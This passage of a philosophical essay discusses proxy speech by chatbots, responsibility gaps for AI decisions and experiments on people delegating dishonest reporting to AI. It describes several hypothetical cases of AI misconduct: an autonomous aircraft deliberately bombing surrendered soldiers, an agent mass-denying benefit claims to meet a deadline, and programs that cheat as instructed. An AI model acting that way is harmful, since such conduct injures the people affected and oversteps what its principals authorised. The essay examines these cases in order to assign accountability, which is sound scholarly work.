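If the benefits office treated the letter's apology as its own, it would be speaking through something else, as organisations usually do. A ministry, for example, speaks through its press officer. Several philosophers think a company can speak through a machine in the same way. On this view a chatbot's output is proxy speech, meaning words that one party or device produces but that count as another's speech act. In Goffman's terms, the machine is the animator and perhaps the author, while the company is the principal. The view is attractive because it doesn't require the machine to believe, intend or answer for anything. Even Butlin and Viebahn, who deny that AI systems can assert, accept that people can use them to generate proxy assertions.

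### The proxy account

Nickel (2013), in *Artificial Speech and Its Authors*, worked out the idea for the software of the time, such as route planners. He first asked when a machine contributes a message of its own instead of passing one on, as a telephone does. He called such a source a "speech actant" and set five conditions for being one:

1. The message's content and force (whether it states, asks or warns, for example) come from the source's own inferences and use of language.
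2. The source actively delivers the message.
3. It is usually sensitive to what makes an utterance suitable in its context, such as relevance.
4. When it presents something as true, it usually responds to the evidence and to the truth.
5. The message could be insincere, in the sense of departing by design from the norms of assertion.

A thermometer fails the first condition. A route planner may meet it, because it can give directions from Amsterdam to Irkutsk that no human has ever considered. It can also meet the fifth condition. If a coffee chain paid the engineers to send drivers past its shops, the directions would be insincere in Nickel's sense, even though the software has no intention to deceive anyone.

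These conditions do not settle who is responsible for the message. Nickel divides the speaker's role between the machine, which supplies the words, and a person or company, which is responsible for what the words do. He compares this to a father, Bart, who sends his eight-year-old daughter Lisa to buy whole wheat flour. Bart does not know the price or the brands, so he leaves those details to her. But if someone asks why she bought whole wheat flour, the question is really for him.

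Nickel thinks it absurd to hold a computer system accountable for a promise, so responsibility must lie with people or companies, "or with nobody at all". He includes nobody because a machine does not become a proxy just by producing sentences; legal and social norms have to assign the responsibility to someone. He foresaw that a company might sell airline tickets through a dialogue system that had missed a price rise, then refuse to honour the sales, saying they did not reflect the company's intentions.

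Green and Michel (2022), in *What Might Machines Mean?*, say more about which words count as the principal's. A state that taxes income at 6 per cent is committed to demanding $3,000 from someone who earns $50,000, even before anyone writes to her. A tax collector who tells a taxpayer that she still owes $198 turns such a commitment into an actual demand. The collector must have authority to speak for the state and must keep within its commitments, but he does not need the elaborate intentions towards the reader that many philosophers require of a speaker.

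Green and Michel argue that a machine could do the collector's job if it had something like beliefs and objectives. In their view, a simple system that posts speeding fines conveys information for a town but does not assert anything. They imagine a police robot that questions drivers and chooses between a warning and a fine of up to twenty euros, and they argue that it would perform speech acts on the police department's behalf. They knew of no such machine in 2022, but AI agents that plan and carry out long tasks are arguably closer to the robot than to the fine-posting system.

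The requirement that a proxy keep within its principal's commitments must concern the kind of statement the proxy has authority to make, such as how much someone owes or whether a claim succeeds. It can't also require the proxy to apply the rules correctly. The benefits office is not committed to denying claims from people whose income is below the limit, so on that reading it would not answer for a letter that mistakenly did so. Green and Michel cannot mean this, because they say that a tax collector who falsified the figures would have lied on behalf of the state.

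According to Ludwig's *Proxy Assertion*, a spokesperson needs authority from the principal, but her listeners must also understand the arrangement and know who has that authority. If these conditions are met, her words commit the principal as if he had spoken, even if he is asleep at the time.

Ludwig also holds that when a spokesperson chooses her own words, the principal is committed to the gist but can disown details he never specifically intended and anything beyond her authority. In 2017, for example, nobody took the Trump administration to be committed to Sean Spicer's remark that Hitler had not sunk to using chemical weapons. Applied to chatbots, this rule would let a company dismiss almost any wrong answer as a detail, because the company intends hardly any of its chatbot's particular sentences.

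A stricter theory may exclude chatbots. In *Proxy Responsibility*, Garcia-Godinez (2026) requires a proxy to be an agent in its own right and to accept the role. The principal is the author of what the proxy does within its authority and must compensate anyone harmed by it, while the proxy is the author of anything it does beyond that authority. He contrasts this with the owner of a dog, who may have to pay for the damage it does but has not acted through it. If chatbots are not agents in his sense, a company's responsibility for its chatbot would be more like the dog owner's. The difference might not matter to a customer who wanted compensation, but it would matter to one who wanted the company to defend or withdraw what the chatbot had told her.

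### Recordings, standing offers and employees

Companies already have several ways to communicate without anyone speaking to the customer live. When a railway plays a recorded announcement, a person has chosen the words. Green and Michel hold that a recording preserves a person's speech act and performs none itself. Ludwig distinguishes recordings from spokespeople by what "I" refers to. It refers to the person who made the recording in the first case and to the spokesperson in the second. A chatbot's "I" fits neither pattern well. For example, "I have issued your refund" from an airline's chatbot is true only if the airline has issued the refund.

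A standing offer is more flexible. A shop that puts up a sign promising to match any lower price commits itself to customers it has never met. Green and Michel describe a similar effect with statements. Someone who asserted in October 2020 that Biden would tackle the pandemic if he won became committed, once he won, to the claim that he would tackle it. She did not have to say anything more. Many automated sales work this way, because the company fixes the terms in advance and the customer's order brings them into effect. A chatbot, however, can produce terms that nobody at the company has considered.

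An employee is a closer comparison for a chatbot, because a hotel receptionist chooses her own words and the hotel usually has to honour what she tells guests. Schneier and Sanders (2026) argue in *If an AI Chatbot Misleads You, Who Is to Blame?* that companies should answer for AI-written summaries as they would for summaries by human writers. Otherwise a company could escape liability for mistakes by replacing its staff with machines.

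A company should perhaps have less freedom to disown a chatbot's statements than an employee's. If a hotel receptionist promises a guest a free week for no reason, the hotel may refuse to honour the promise, but the receptionist still has to explain herself. Nobody is left to answer for the same promise if a chatbot makes it and the hotel disowns it.

### Löhr's objection

In *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps* (2025), Guido Löhr says he thinks the proxy account fails for more sophisticated chatbots. In his view, speakers owe their commitments to particular people, as the pharmacist owed hers to the patient and not to the man who overheard, whereas a careless driver who injures someone answers to the whole community. When a chatbot makes a false statement or breaks a promise, the user looks for someone who owes her an explanation or an apology, and Löhr argues that often nobody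 does. He calls this a speech act responsibility gap.

Löhr's examples involve Alexa 2.0, an imagined successor to Amazon's voice assistant that controls the devices in a home, provides companionship and keeps learning after it is sold. According to its manual, it may need a year or so to adapt to its owner. If a user orders chocolate through it and receives socks, Löhr agrees that Amazon owes her an apology and that Alexa is only a proxy. He adds that such an order need not involve speech, since it is much like clicking a button on a website.

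In another example, the user tells Alexa to turn on the oven at six and comes home to cold food. Amazon's technicians find no fault and tell her that the device sometimes makes mistakes and has to learn from them, so Löhr concludes that Amazon is not responsible for the cold food. In a third, Alexa "promises" to buy a new product when it goes on sale but fails to do so. The user wants to know why, but Amazon can only check that the program is working and cannot explain this failure. If such failures continued long enough, Amazon would be answerable for selling a defective product, but Löhr treats that as a separate broken promise.

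In the oven and promise examples, then, Alexa seems to owe the user something that Amazon does not. Löhr presents this result as a dilemma. Either chatbots do not speak, and we have no language for what they do, or we must widen our notion of responsibility to include them. He prefers to widen it. However, he has since taken a different view for legal purposes. In the abstract of his talk *Responsibility gaps meet Wittgenstein* (2025), he argues that the choice between concepts of speech depends on society's goals, and that legislation should not treat language models' output as speech.

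### Learning and control

Speakers owe their commitments to particular people, but this does not by itself count against the proxy account, because organisations also have obligations to particular people. Amazon owes the chocolate to the customer who ordered it, not to her neighbours. Löhr's objection therefore depends on the claim that Amazon does not owe what Alexa appears to owe. He supports this claim by appealing to learning and lack of control.

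The appeal to learning comes from the philosopher Andreas Matthias, who argued that manufacturers cannot answer for machines that change themselves in use. That argument fits most current chatbots poorly. Developers usually leave a model's trained weights, the numbers that determine its responses, unchanged between versions. *Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes requests to a language model as "stateless", meaning the model keeps no memory of earlier ones. If an assistant seems to remember that a user is vegan, the surrounding software has usually saved a note and added it to later requests. The company designs that software and can normally inspect what it has saved. Löhr writes that some existing apps adjust their networks to each user, and his premise would fit any product that did so.

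Stored notes and instructions make a chatbot harder to predict, since two people may get different answers to the same question, but they can also help the company explain a failure. For example, Alexa can buy something next month only if a program has recorded the task. If Amazon found no such record, it could tell the user that the system had generated a promise to buy the item without scheduling the purchase. Amazon would then have to fix the fault, since the user could hardly do so by instructing Alexa.

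Saying that the chatbot is still learning would be a weak excuse in any case. If a trainee pharmacist gives a customer the wrong dose, the pharmacy cannot ask the customer to wait until the trainee improves. The pharmacy chose to put him at the counter, and his inexperience is a reason to supervise him more closely. A clear warning may reasonably lower a buyer's expectations of an oven timer, but Amazon wrote the warning itself and should not be able to excuse every mistake by predicting it.

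Proxy speech does not require anyone to be able to foresee or prevent a particular sentence, though Löhr is right that perhaps nobody at Amazon could. Bart does not know which flour Lisa will choose, and Nickel counts the route planner as an original source partly because its engineers did not determine its directions. Löhr attributes to Green and Michel the view that machines speak for the engineers who designed them, but in that passage they are reporting Nickel's view. Nickel himself mentions the person or company that deploys the system, so an engineer's lack of control does not settle whether the company speaks through its chatbot.

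The deployer can also know that some answers will be wrong without knowing which ones. Schneier and Sanders mention tests that found mistakes in about 10 per cent of Google's AI search summaries. A company that knows its error rate and still offers the service has decided to accept those errors, and users can ask it to justify that decision.

In another of Löhr's examples, Alexa wrongly reports that the sun is shining. He thinks it would be inappropriate to hold Amazon responsible. A complaint would be odd, but perhaps only because so little is at stake. If Alexa had told the user that a flooded road was open, it would seem natural to complain to Amazon.

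Neither side of Löhr's dilemma is as forced as he suggests. If chatbots do not speak, we can still describe what they do using Green and Michel's term "verbal signaling", which covers output that a system produces to convey information, whether or not it performs a speech act. Cousens, in *Large Language Models in Large Language Games*, proposes that the force of an utterance depends on what it adds to the "conversational score", roughly a running record of what the participants have said and committed themselves to. On this view, an emailed job offer could be a real offer even if a language model wrote it. But someone would still have to decide whose commitment to record, and the employer is the obvious candidate.

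Holding Alexa responsible too would give the user something to blame, but it would not replace her lost dinner. It might also help companies avoid blame. When Air Canada's chatbot promised a discount, the airline tried to avoid responsibility by arguing that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions.

### Three settings

The proxy account is strongest in customer service. Suppose a passenger asks an airline's chatbot whether she can take her cello into the cabin if she buys a seat for it, and the chatbot says yes and quotes a fare. The airline put the chatbot on its website to answer such questions, and only the airline can let the cello on board. DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026) reports that courts in Canada and Germany have rejected the argument that a company's website chatbot is a third party. The passenger may also have nobody else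 to ask. In October 2025, SpaceDaily reported a Dutch regulator's warning that chatbots were becoming companies' main point of contact while customers found it harder to reach a person.

An airline's chatbot does not always speak for the airline. A customer who spends an hour coaxing it into selling her a flight to Tokyo for one euro should realise that the airline has not authorised that fare. If she asks whether her quartet should replace its viola player, the chatbot's answer does not represent the airline's opinion.

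A general assistant is a harder case. Suppose a man asks one whether he should leave his job to care for his father, and it tells him how much notice he must give and recommends that he leave. Williams and Bayne object to the proxy account partly because a proxy typically has a clear principal, and it is doubtful that this recommendation has one. The company that runs the assistant has no view about the man's job. A human spokesperson who gave contradictory answers would have to say which one stood. The assistant might have given the man the opposite advice if he had worded his question differently, and the company would probably not have noticed.

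Ludwig's distinction between gist and detail helps somewhat. The company could be committed to offering a reasonably reliable assistant without being committed to each recommendation. But the notice period is a matter of fact, and if the company sells the assistant as a source of facts, it has a much weaker case for disowning a wrong answer. A single reply can therefore include both a sentence that is plausibly the company's and one that is nobody's, and nothing shows the man which is which. If a bank built a financial adviser on the same model, the bank would be a more plausible principal than the model's developer, because the bank gave the adviser its role.

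The account is hardest to defend for a companion character. Suppose the character tells a lonely subscriber, "I missed you today." If the company were the principal, it would have told him, and perhaps thousands of others, that it had missed them. If the character then fails to mention his birthday after promising to remember it, he is disappointed in the character, not the company. Löhr's gap seems real here. If Magnus and colleagues are right, the character cannot apologise to him. The company could apologise for distressing him, but it could not apologise as the friend who forgot his birthday.

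The company is only partly like a novelist, who does not assert what her characters say. A reader cannot get answers about his divorce from a novel, and some of the chatbot character's statements are about the company. If the subscriber hesitates to confide a secret and the character replies, "This stays between us", only the company can keep that promise, because it holds the record of the conversation. If he reasonably believes the promise, he has much the same claim on the company as the cellist has on the airline.

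A company may want its chatbot's words to be legally protected as speech without being considered the speaker itself. *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (2025) describes an example from the Garcia lawsuit against Character.AI, which runs companion chatbots. In its motion to dismiss, the company asserted that users had a constitutional right to receive the chatbot's "speech", even if the chatbot was not legally a speaker. According to the paper, it is unclear how the words could be speech if they were not the chatbot's. Treating the chatbot as the company's proxy would make the company the speaker, but the company would then have to answer for the words.

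### What makes a company the principal

Whether a company speaks through its chatbot probably depends most on whether it invites people to rely on the answers. Ludwig's condition about the audience explains why, since people need some reason to take the words as the company's. An airline gives passengers a reason when it puts its name on a chatbot and tells them to ask it about their bookings, and a stronger reason if it also removes the telephone number. A company that offers a tool for drafting short stories has not invited anyone to believe the stories.

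Control also matters, but it should mean control over the service rather than over each sentence. The company chooses the subjects the chatbot covers, the documents it draws on and the actions it can take. The company can also read complaints and correct mistakes. Ludwig suggests that if a principal knows what a spokesperson has said and has had a chance to disown it, people may take silence as endorsement. A company that discovers a recurring false answer and leaves it in place has therefore made that answer harder to disown. The company's control over the outcome matters as well, because a promised refund means little unless it comes from someone who can pay.

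Profiting from a chatbot is weaker evidence that a company speaks through it. A bookshop's landlord profits from the books without asserting anything in them. Profit may make it fair for a company to pay for the harm its chatbot causes, but that responsibility is closer to a dog owner's for the dog than to a speaker's for their words.

A disclaimer can narrow what the company has authorised if it is specific and the user sees it in time. For example, an airline could state that its chatbot cannot agree special fares and direct passengers to a person who can. A general notice that AI makes mistakes narrows that authority much less, especially if the company is urging people to use the chatbot instead of its staff. Such a notice at the foot of the benefits office's letters would give the claimant a good reason to check the figures, but it would not release the office from reviewing her case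 within the fourteen days promised in the letter.

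## Who is responsible when a machine decides

If the benefits office speaks through its letter, it has to stand by the words, but that does not settle who is to blame for the decision the letter reports. Even if the office reviews the case within fourteen days, as promised, the claimant can still ask whose fault it was that she had no rent money in April. It may be nobody's fault, and philosophers call this possibility a responsibility gap.

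### Control and foresight

Most accounts of moral responsibility require that a person had enough control over what happened and knew what her actions might lead to. *It Is Not About AI, It's About Humans*, a paper on medical AI, extends the knowledge requirement to what she could reasonably have been expected to know, so ignorance excuses her only if it was reasonable. *Responsibility Gaps and Retributive Dispositions* gives the example of a driver whose wheel comes off. She is blameless for the damage if she drove responsibly, had the car checked regularly and could not have foreseen the failure. If she had skipped the checks for three years, her ignorance would count against her.

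The claim that learning machines prevent both conditions from being met comes from Matthias, in *The responsibility gap* (2004). With an ordinary machine, he argues, control passes from the maker to the operator through the operating manual. The manual specifies what the machine will do in normal use, so an operator who follows it can predict the results and accepts responsibility for them. A man who burns down his house with a candle is to blame, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is to blame, because people don't expect candles to explode. Sometimes nobody is at fault and society bears the loss, as when a technician on Earth steers a vehicle across Mars in a sandstorm, with signals taking 20 minutes to arrive, and it falls into a hole.

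Matthias then describes an office elevator that learns by trial and error to adjust to the building's traffic. One day it leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and he misses a meeting, which causes a considerable loss. The manufacturer built the elevator properly, but the elevator has since changed its own settings, so the manufacturer could not predict or prevent the wait. The manufacturer also could not have removed such errors in advance, because a machine that learns by trial and error has to make some. Matthias concludes that society must either give up such machines, which he thinks unrealistic, or face a responsibility gap.

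His argument relies on two obstacles. The first is that the machine keeps changing in use, which is not true of most current language models. The second is that people cannot directly read what a neural network has learned and can only test it and watch what it does. This second obstacle applies to the benefits system. Its makers could test it on ten thousand old files and still not know which future files it will get wrong.

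Two of Matthias's footnotes weaken his conclusion more than he acknowledges. In one, he concedes that the manufacturer might be responsible for selling such elevators without proper warning, but sets this aside as "a different point". In the other, he admits that people can predict the behaviour of learning machines statistically. But he argues that even if 97 per cent of elevators run within 1 per cent of their best performance, this guarantees nothing about a particular error and so does not help to assign responsibility. The benefits case, discussed later, gives some reason to doubt that argument.

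### A machine that commits a war crime

*Killer Robots* (Sparrow, 2007) describes a case that would be hard to put down to bad luck. An aircraft controlled by an AI system deliberately bombs soldiers who have laid down their weapons. Its targeting works perfectly, and it has reasons for the attack, perhaps that guarding prisoners would take too many resources. A human pilot who did this would face trial for a war crime. Sparrow asks whom we should try when the pilot is an AI system.

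He considers the programmers first. They are responsible if they were negligent. But if they warned the buyers that the weapon could attack the wrong targets, the people who use it take on that risk. And if the weapon learns, it may act on its experience more than on its programming. Blaming the programmers would then be like blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home.

Armies prefer to hold the commanding officer responsible, as they do when artillery shells land off target. Sparrow accepts this comparison for the weapons of his time but thinks it fails once a weapon really chooses its own targets, because the officer does not control the choice.

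The remaining candidate is the machine itself. Sparrow held, as he later did with Flenady, that only something that can suffer punishment can be responsible. He adds that if we punished it and it turned out to be innocent, its suffering would have to make us feel we had wronged it. He doubts that machines will ever meet this condition. If one did, it would count as a person, and sending it into battle would no longer spare anyone's life.

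Sparrow compares autonomous weapons to child soldiers, who have enough autonomy to escape their commanders' control but too little to answer for what they do. He concludes that using the weapons would be unethical, because killing people in war when nobody can take responsibility for their deaths treats them like vermin.

Sparrow's comparison with child soldiers may work against him. If a commander gives a ten-year-old a rifle and sends him into a village, most people would hold the commander responsible for the killings that follow, and would blame him more because he could not control the boy. Sparrow objects that it is unfair to punish an officer for acts he could not control, but an officer who could have used a different weapon did control the choice of weapon. Schulzke, in *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, replies to Sparrow that the military chain of command already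 provides a way to divide responsibility for what such weapons do. That may well be right for armies, which keep records of who ordered what.

### Many hands and other barriers

In large organisations, so many people contribute to an outcome that none of them seems accountable for it. This is the problem of many hands, which an article on AIhub credits to Dennis Thompson. In 1996 the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum listed it as the first of four barriers to accountability in a society that relies on computers. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022), which she co-wrote, examines how machine learning has changed all four.

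Software was already the work of many hands in 1996, since teams wrote different parts of a program and borrowed others from outside. Machine learning adds more stages. One group turns a practical problem into something a model can learn, others collect data, train several models and choose between them, and another monitors the chosen model in use. They often start from a general model that a different company trained, which is also the work of many hands. Cooper and colleagues think that the general model's maker may share the blame for harm in a specific use if it never made clear what the model was for. They think tracing such harms to their source is difficult but possible.

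Nissenbaum's second barrier was the habit of treating bugs as natural hazards that are nobody's fault. Cooper and colleagues observe that this excuse has become more plausible because any useful classifier makes some mistakes. Engineers distrust a classifier that scores 100 per cent because it has probably memorised its training examples.

The third barrier is the computer as scapegoat. Once people have blamed the computer, they tend to stop looking for anyone else who is responsible. Nissenbaum compared this to blaming the bullet for a shooting. Cooper and colleagues imagine a tumour detector that is 94 per cent accurate both in tests and in hospitals. Its engineers can dismiss each missed tumour as part of the expected 6 per cent, but that 6 per cent results from human decisions. In a footnote, they describe how developers could switch between excuses. If a patient does not accept the overall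 error rate as an explanation for her missed tumour, the developers can call the error a bug, and if she rejects that, they can say the detector is working to specification.

The last barrier is ownership without liability. Software companies have long claimed strong property rights in their products while using licence terms to disclaim liability for the harm those products cause. Some now cite trade secrets to keep auditors out, and some blame the user, which Cooper and colleagues say has happened after accidents involving Tesla's Autopilot.

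In Matthias's cases nobody is to blame, whereas Nissenbaum's barriers mostly stop people from finding or admitting who is. Löhr reserves the term "responsibility gap" for Matthias's cases. Better records and stricter rules can deal with Nissenbaum's barriers, though the two situations may feel the same to a claimant who has lost her rent money.

### Two thousand wrong denials

Suppose the benefits office handles 100,000 claims a year, and tests before the launch found that the system wrongly denies 2 per cent of them. The office should expect about 2,000 wrong denials a year. If the errors were independent of one another, the total would fall between 1,900 and 2,100 in well over nine years out of ten. The director who signs the contract can foresee this harm about as precisely as next year's wage bill. But nobody can foresee whether a particular claimant will be wrongly denied, only that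 her risk is one in fifty before the system reads her file.

The office could be responsible for her denial, although Matthias would say that we can't learn who is responsible from the total. A driver who speeds past a school every morning has no particular child in mind, but if he hits one, we blame him for hitting that child and not just for speeding. He is to blame because he foresaw that kind of harm and had no right to impose the risk. Whether the office is responsible therefore depends on whether it had a right to impose this risk, which we can't determine from an error rate alone.

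Much depends on how often the office's clerks used to make the same mistake. If they wrongly denied 3 per cent of claims, the system spares 1,000 people a year, but if they wrongly denied 1 per cent, it harms 1,000 more. The work needed to catch mistakes matters too. If the office denies 30,000 claims a year in all and a clerk needs fifteen minutes to check each one, checking them all would take 7,500 hours, or roughly five full-time jobs. If the office chooses not to pay five people to look for 2,000 errors, it can be asked to defend that choice.

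The errors are also unlikely to be independent. If the system counts every transfer from a relative as income, its mistakes will affect people who lend to and borrow from their families. A few dozen appeals should reveal the pattern, and after that the office knows which kinds of claimant it is harming.

It also doesn't help the office much to say that nobody can see inside the system. *Responsibility Gaps and Black Box Healthcare AI* borrows Holly Smith's term "benighting act" for an act by which someone culpably worsens their own knowledge, and buying an opaque system may be one. The paper adds that a hospital which refuses such a system also limits its knowledge, because it keeps the errors and biases of its doctors. That is a fair defence for a hospital whose only accurate scanner is opaque, but a poor one for a benefits office if ordinary software could apply the published income rules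 and show its working.

The possible grounds for blame, then, look something like this.

| Party | Fair grounds for blame | Poor grounds for blame |
|---|---|---|
| Director and managers of the office | Choosing this system when a better one was available, refusing to pay for checks, ignoring a pattern in the appeals | Failing to predict this claimant's denial |
| Company that set up the system | Never testing it on loans and gifts, understating the error rate | The office's failure to check denials, if the company told it to |
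| Company that built the language model | Promoting it for benefit decisions without evidence that it was suitable | An income rule that it never saw |
| Clerk | Hearing the same complaint forty times and telling nobody | The denial itself |

Perhaps none of the fair grounds for blame applies. The system might be better than the clerks, the company might be honest about the system's faults, and the appeals process might be well staffed. The wrong denial would then be like a rare side effect of a worthwhile vaccine, and nobody would be to blame for it.

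She would still be owed her money and an explanation, though the office may be unable to explain the decision. The Blog of the APA's *Responsibility and Automated Decision Making* (2023) points out that a computer can consider only the kinds of data it is equipped to receive. A system with no place to record a loan can't consider one. A language model could read the claimant's loan agreement, but only if the office gives her a way to submit it and lets it affect the result. Buddeberg (2026), in *Shared Responsibility for the Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence*, writes that when nobody understands how a system reached a result, a human intermediary cannot justify the result and can at best explain why people use the system. The office could therefore have good reasons for using the system and still be unable to justify denying her claim.

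### Whether there is a gap at all

Several philosophers doubt that responsibility gaps exist, or that they matter. *Find the Gap* (Vallor and Vierkant, 2024) attributes to Himmelreich and Johnson the reply that whoever uses a predictably unpredictable machine is responsible for the harm, because they could have chosen not to use it. This reply works well for a firm that installs an adaptive elevator for convenience. It is less convincing when refusing the machine would do more harm than using it. A hospital that adopts an opaque but much better cancer test has not obviously done anything wrong, even to a patient who gets a wrong result.

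Sebastian Köhler and colleagues, and separately Daniel Tigard, question whether anyone ought to be responsible in these cases. Löhr reports the objection that some of them may simply be accidents. People also have established ways of holding someone accountable for things that are unpredictable and cannot answer for themselves, such as a dog that bites. Tigard thinks there is no responsibility gap once we recognise how many forms responsibility takes, including the demand to do better in future.

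Hindriks and Veluwenkamp (2023) make the sceptical case most concisely in *The risks of autonomous machines*. They argue that either no one is to blame for the harm, or designers, manufacturers or regulators are indirectly to blame, so there is never blame that no one bears. In their view, the important question is whether the machine's level of risk is morally acceptable, which is roughly the question that the invented figures raised about the benefits office.

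Königs (2022), in *Artificial intelligence and responsibility gaps*, allows that autonomous systems may create responsibility gaps but doubts that these need trouble us. Champagne, in *"Responsibility" Plus "Gap" Equals "Problem"*, answers that a responsibility gap that bothers nobody makes no more sense than a calamity that bothers nobody. They disagree partly about what "gap" means. Champagne is right by definition if it means that someone who ought to be responsible is missing. But if it means only that nobody meets the conditions for responsibility, a further argument is needed to show that anything is wrong. *What responsibility gaps are and what they should be* (2025) calls the present concept defective and proposes splitting it into one concept for problems of knowledge and another for misplaced control.

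The sceptics have a strong case against Matthias, and it defeats his elevator example. Their argument seems to me to need only a small correction of tone.

 Either the manufacturer sold it carelessly or the executive was unlucky, and neither possibility leaves blame without an owner.

Sparrow's weapon is a harder case for them because he stipulates that its attack was deliberate, and so not an accident in the usual sense. If the commander had been reckless, the commander would be to blame. But if the weapon had behaved well for years and everyone had good reason to trust it, nobody would be to blame for the massacre. How disturbing that is depends on whether the machine really acted for ends of its own or merely malfunctioned in a complicated way.

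The sceptics also do little for people who face Nissenbaum's barriers. Knowing that some designer or manager is indirectly to blame hardly helps a claimant who can't find out which one. Cooper and colleagues favour strict liability here, which would make those best placed to prevent a harm pay for it without proof of fault. Buddeberg proposes a broader shared responsibility, in which everyone involved, including the public, keeps examining how society uses AI and by what standards. That may improve the rules for later claimants, but it still leaves this claimant with no one to contact about her case.

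### Punishment and vulnerability

In 2016 the philosopher John Danaher described a "retribution gap". When something terrible happens, people want to see a culprit punished. A machine that caused the harm is not a fitting target, and the people around it may not deserve punishment. The desire to punish then goes unsatisfied or is directed at someone innocent. Hindriks and Veluwenkamp's reply does not solve this problem, because when no one is to blame for a harm, no one is a fitting target for that desire.

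Whether this is a loss depends on what punishment is for. Someone who thinks wrongdoers deserve to suffer will think justice demands something nobody can provide, while someone who values punishment only as a deterrent will worry mainly about scapegoats. The gap also matters more for some harms than for others. Few people would want anyone punished for the March deposit. But Vallor and Vierkant imagine a driverless vehicle that ploughs through a crowded homeless camp to avoid a traffic jam, and doubt that a corporate fine would satisfy the victims.

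Vallor and Vierkant think the debate about control and knowledge is a "red herring", because people often lack both. Hidden biases, hunger and tiredness affect people's choices, and people invent reasons afterwards without realising it. Vallor and Vierkant acknowledge that some of the psychological findings behind this are disputed, but if responsibility required full control and self-knowledge, hardly anyone would ever be responsible for anything.

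Vallor and Vierkant turn to Manuel Vargas and Victoria McGeer, who justify blame by what it does for people over time. Someone who faces the resentment of a person she has hurt may learn to take more care. This works because each is vulnerable to the other. Resentment does not affect software, and although it would affect the people who build and run the software, they often do not hear complaints from the people they affect. Vallor and Vierkant call this the vulnerability gap.

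The benefits office fits the description well. The clerk hears the claimant's distress and minds it, but she can't change anything. An engineer who could change how the system treats loans has never taken a call from a distressed claimant. This is close to Roy's point that speakers have something to lose, but here the loss includes the discomfort of facing someone you have harmed.

However, their own test can count against them. They dismiss control and knowledge because human beings lack these too, but senior officials were insulated from claimants long before AI. Automation removes the official who read the file and could feel ashamed of a careless decision. So the vulnerability gap is probably an old problem of bureaucracy that AI makes worse. The sceptics' replies don't refute it, though, because it can exist even where blame is easy to assign. A court could find the office at fault and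 order it to pay while everyone who designed the system remained untouched by what had happened.

### Open-ended instructions and chains of agents

Most of these arguments concern machines that do one job. Klenk (2025), in *The Ethics of Generative AI*, observes that people now use generative systems throughout their ordinary work to draft messages, organise tasks and recommend decisions, which can make it unclear how to divide responsibility between developers, deployers and users. Users may also defer to a system as they would to a colleague, even when they know it understands nothing. Klenk concludes that generative AI "redistributes and sometimes obscures" responsibility rather than eliminating it.

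AI agents are especially hard to fit into Matthias's account of ordinary machines, in which the manual divides responsibility between maker and operator. No manual can list the expected results for an agent that accepts any instruction in plain language. Suppose a manager at the benefits office tells an agent to clear the housing backlog by Friday, and it denies every claim with an unexplained deposit because denials close files fastest. It is hard to call this either misuse or a defect, since the manager never asked for denials and the vendor sold a product that follows instructions. If a human clerk had done this, the office could say the clerk should have known better, because people broadly agree on how an employee should read a vague order. They have no comparable standard for software yet. Still, the manager could have foreseen that a vague order with a deadline would invite shortcuts,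 and the vendor could have foreseen that customers would give vague orders.

Agents can also pass work to one another. For example, the office's agent might send the claimant's bank records to another company's agent to sort the deposits. If the second agent labels her brother's repayment "probably income", the first might enter it as income without any human seeing the word "probably".

*Uncovering the gap* (2025) argues that responsibility gaps in AI come down to either many hands or collective responsibility. The example is a case of many hands, although some of the hands are AI agents rather than people. It may be easier to investigate than a similar mistake made only by people, because agents that exchange text can leave a record of every message, while two clerks talking in a corridor leave none. The record would show where the word "probably" was dropped, but not who should have prevented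 that, which depends on who connected the agents and who decided what they could do without asking.

Treating the chain as a collective, as the law treats a company, works less well. A company has assets and directors who can be questioned, but two agents from different suppliers share neither. The claimant cannot know that the second agent exists, and she will complain to the office whichever agent left out the word.

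## How people behave when they delegate decisions and messages to AI

When the manager at the benefits office can tell an agent to clear the backlog by Friday, she does not have to state what she would be doing to people. If she had to type "deny every claim with an unexplained deposit", she might stop. Experiments can test whether people ask for worse conduct when they can leave the details to a machine. If they do, delegation weakens responsibility before any harm occurs.

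### Instructing a machine to cheat

*Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) reports thirteen experiments that rely mainly on the die-roll task. A participant sees a die roll on her screen and reports the number. She earns one cent for reporting a one, two cents for a two and so on up to six, and she can report a six whatever she saw. People's behaviour in this task predicts some of their conduct elsewhere, such as whether they dodge fares on public transport.

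In the first experiment, 597 Americans each saw the same ten die rolls. Honest reports earned 35 cents and reporting ten sixes earned 60, so cheating could gain them at most 25 cents. One group reported the rolls themselves. The other three groups had to have a simple program report for them, and each instructed it in a different way.

| Method | What the participant did | Honest participants |
|---|---|---|
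| No machine | Reported each roll in person | About 95% |
| Explicit rules | Stated which number to report for each possible roll | About 75% |
| Examples | Chose one of three sets of past reports to train the program | About 50% |
| General goal | Set a dial with seven positions, from "maximize accuracy" to "maximize profit" | About 15% |

A second experiment, with 801 people, made delegation optional. About half of those who could delegate did so, whichever method they had, and they cheated at nearly the same rates as in the first experiment.

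Köbis and colleagues' explanation is that most people want to see themselves as honest, and a dial lets them profit from false reports without spelling out a lie. This cannot explain the whole pattern, because honesty still fell by 20 percentage points in the rules group, where cheating meant explicitly telling the program to report, say, a two as a six. The researchers had not expected that drop.

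In the figure for the dial, only people who turned it all the way to accuracy counted as honest, so someone one position away counted as a partial cheat. The main results still held when Köbis and colleagues compared the numbers people reported instead of these categories. A harder problem is that including a profit setting on the dial may suggest that using it is allowed, and people who reported their own rolls had no such setting.

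### Plain language and obedience

The manager would probably give her instructions in ordinary language, as 390 participants did in a later experiment. Each wrote one set of instructions for a human agent and another for a chatbot. Participants requested some cheating in about a quarter of the instructions, and Köbis and colleagues found no evidence that they requested more from the chatbot than from the human agent.

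This null result suggests that how people give instructions matters more than whether a machine receives them. No participant in these experiments used a dial to instruct a human agent, but managers have long set vague targets for their staff, so part of the effect may be much older than AI.

A tax version of the experiment did find a difference between human and machine agents. Its 695 participants earned money by sorting numbers, then had to declare their income and pay 35 per cent of the declared amount to the Red Cross. On average, they intended human agents to declare 85 per cent of their income and machines to declare 83 per cent. The gap is statistically reliable but small, though a two-point drop in declared income would matter across a whole country.

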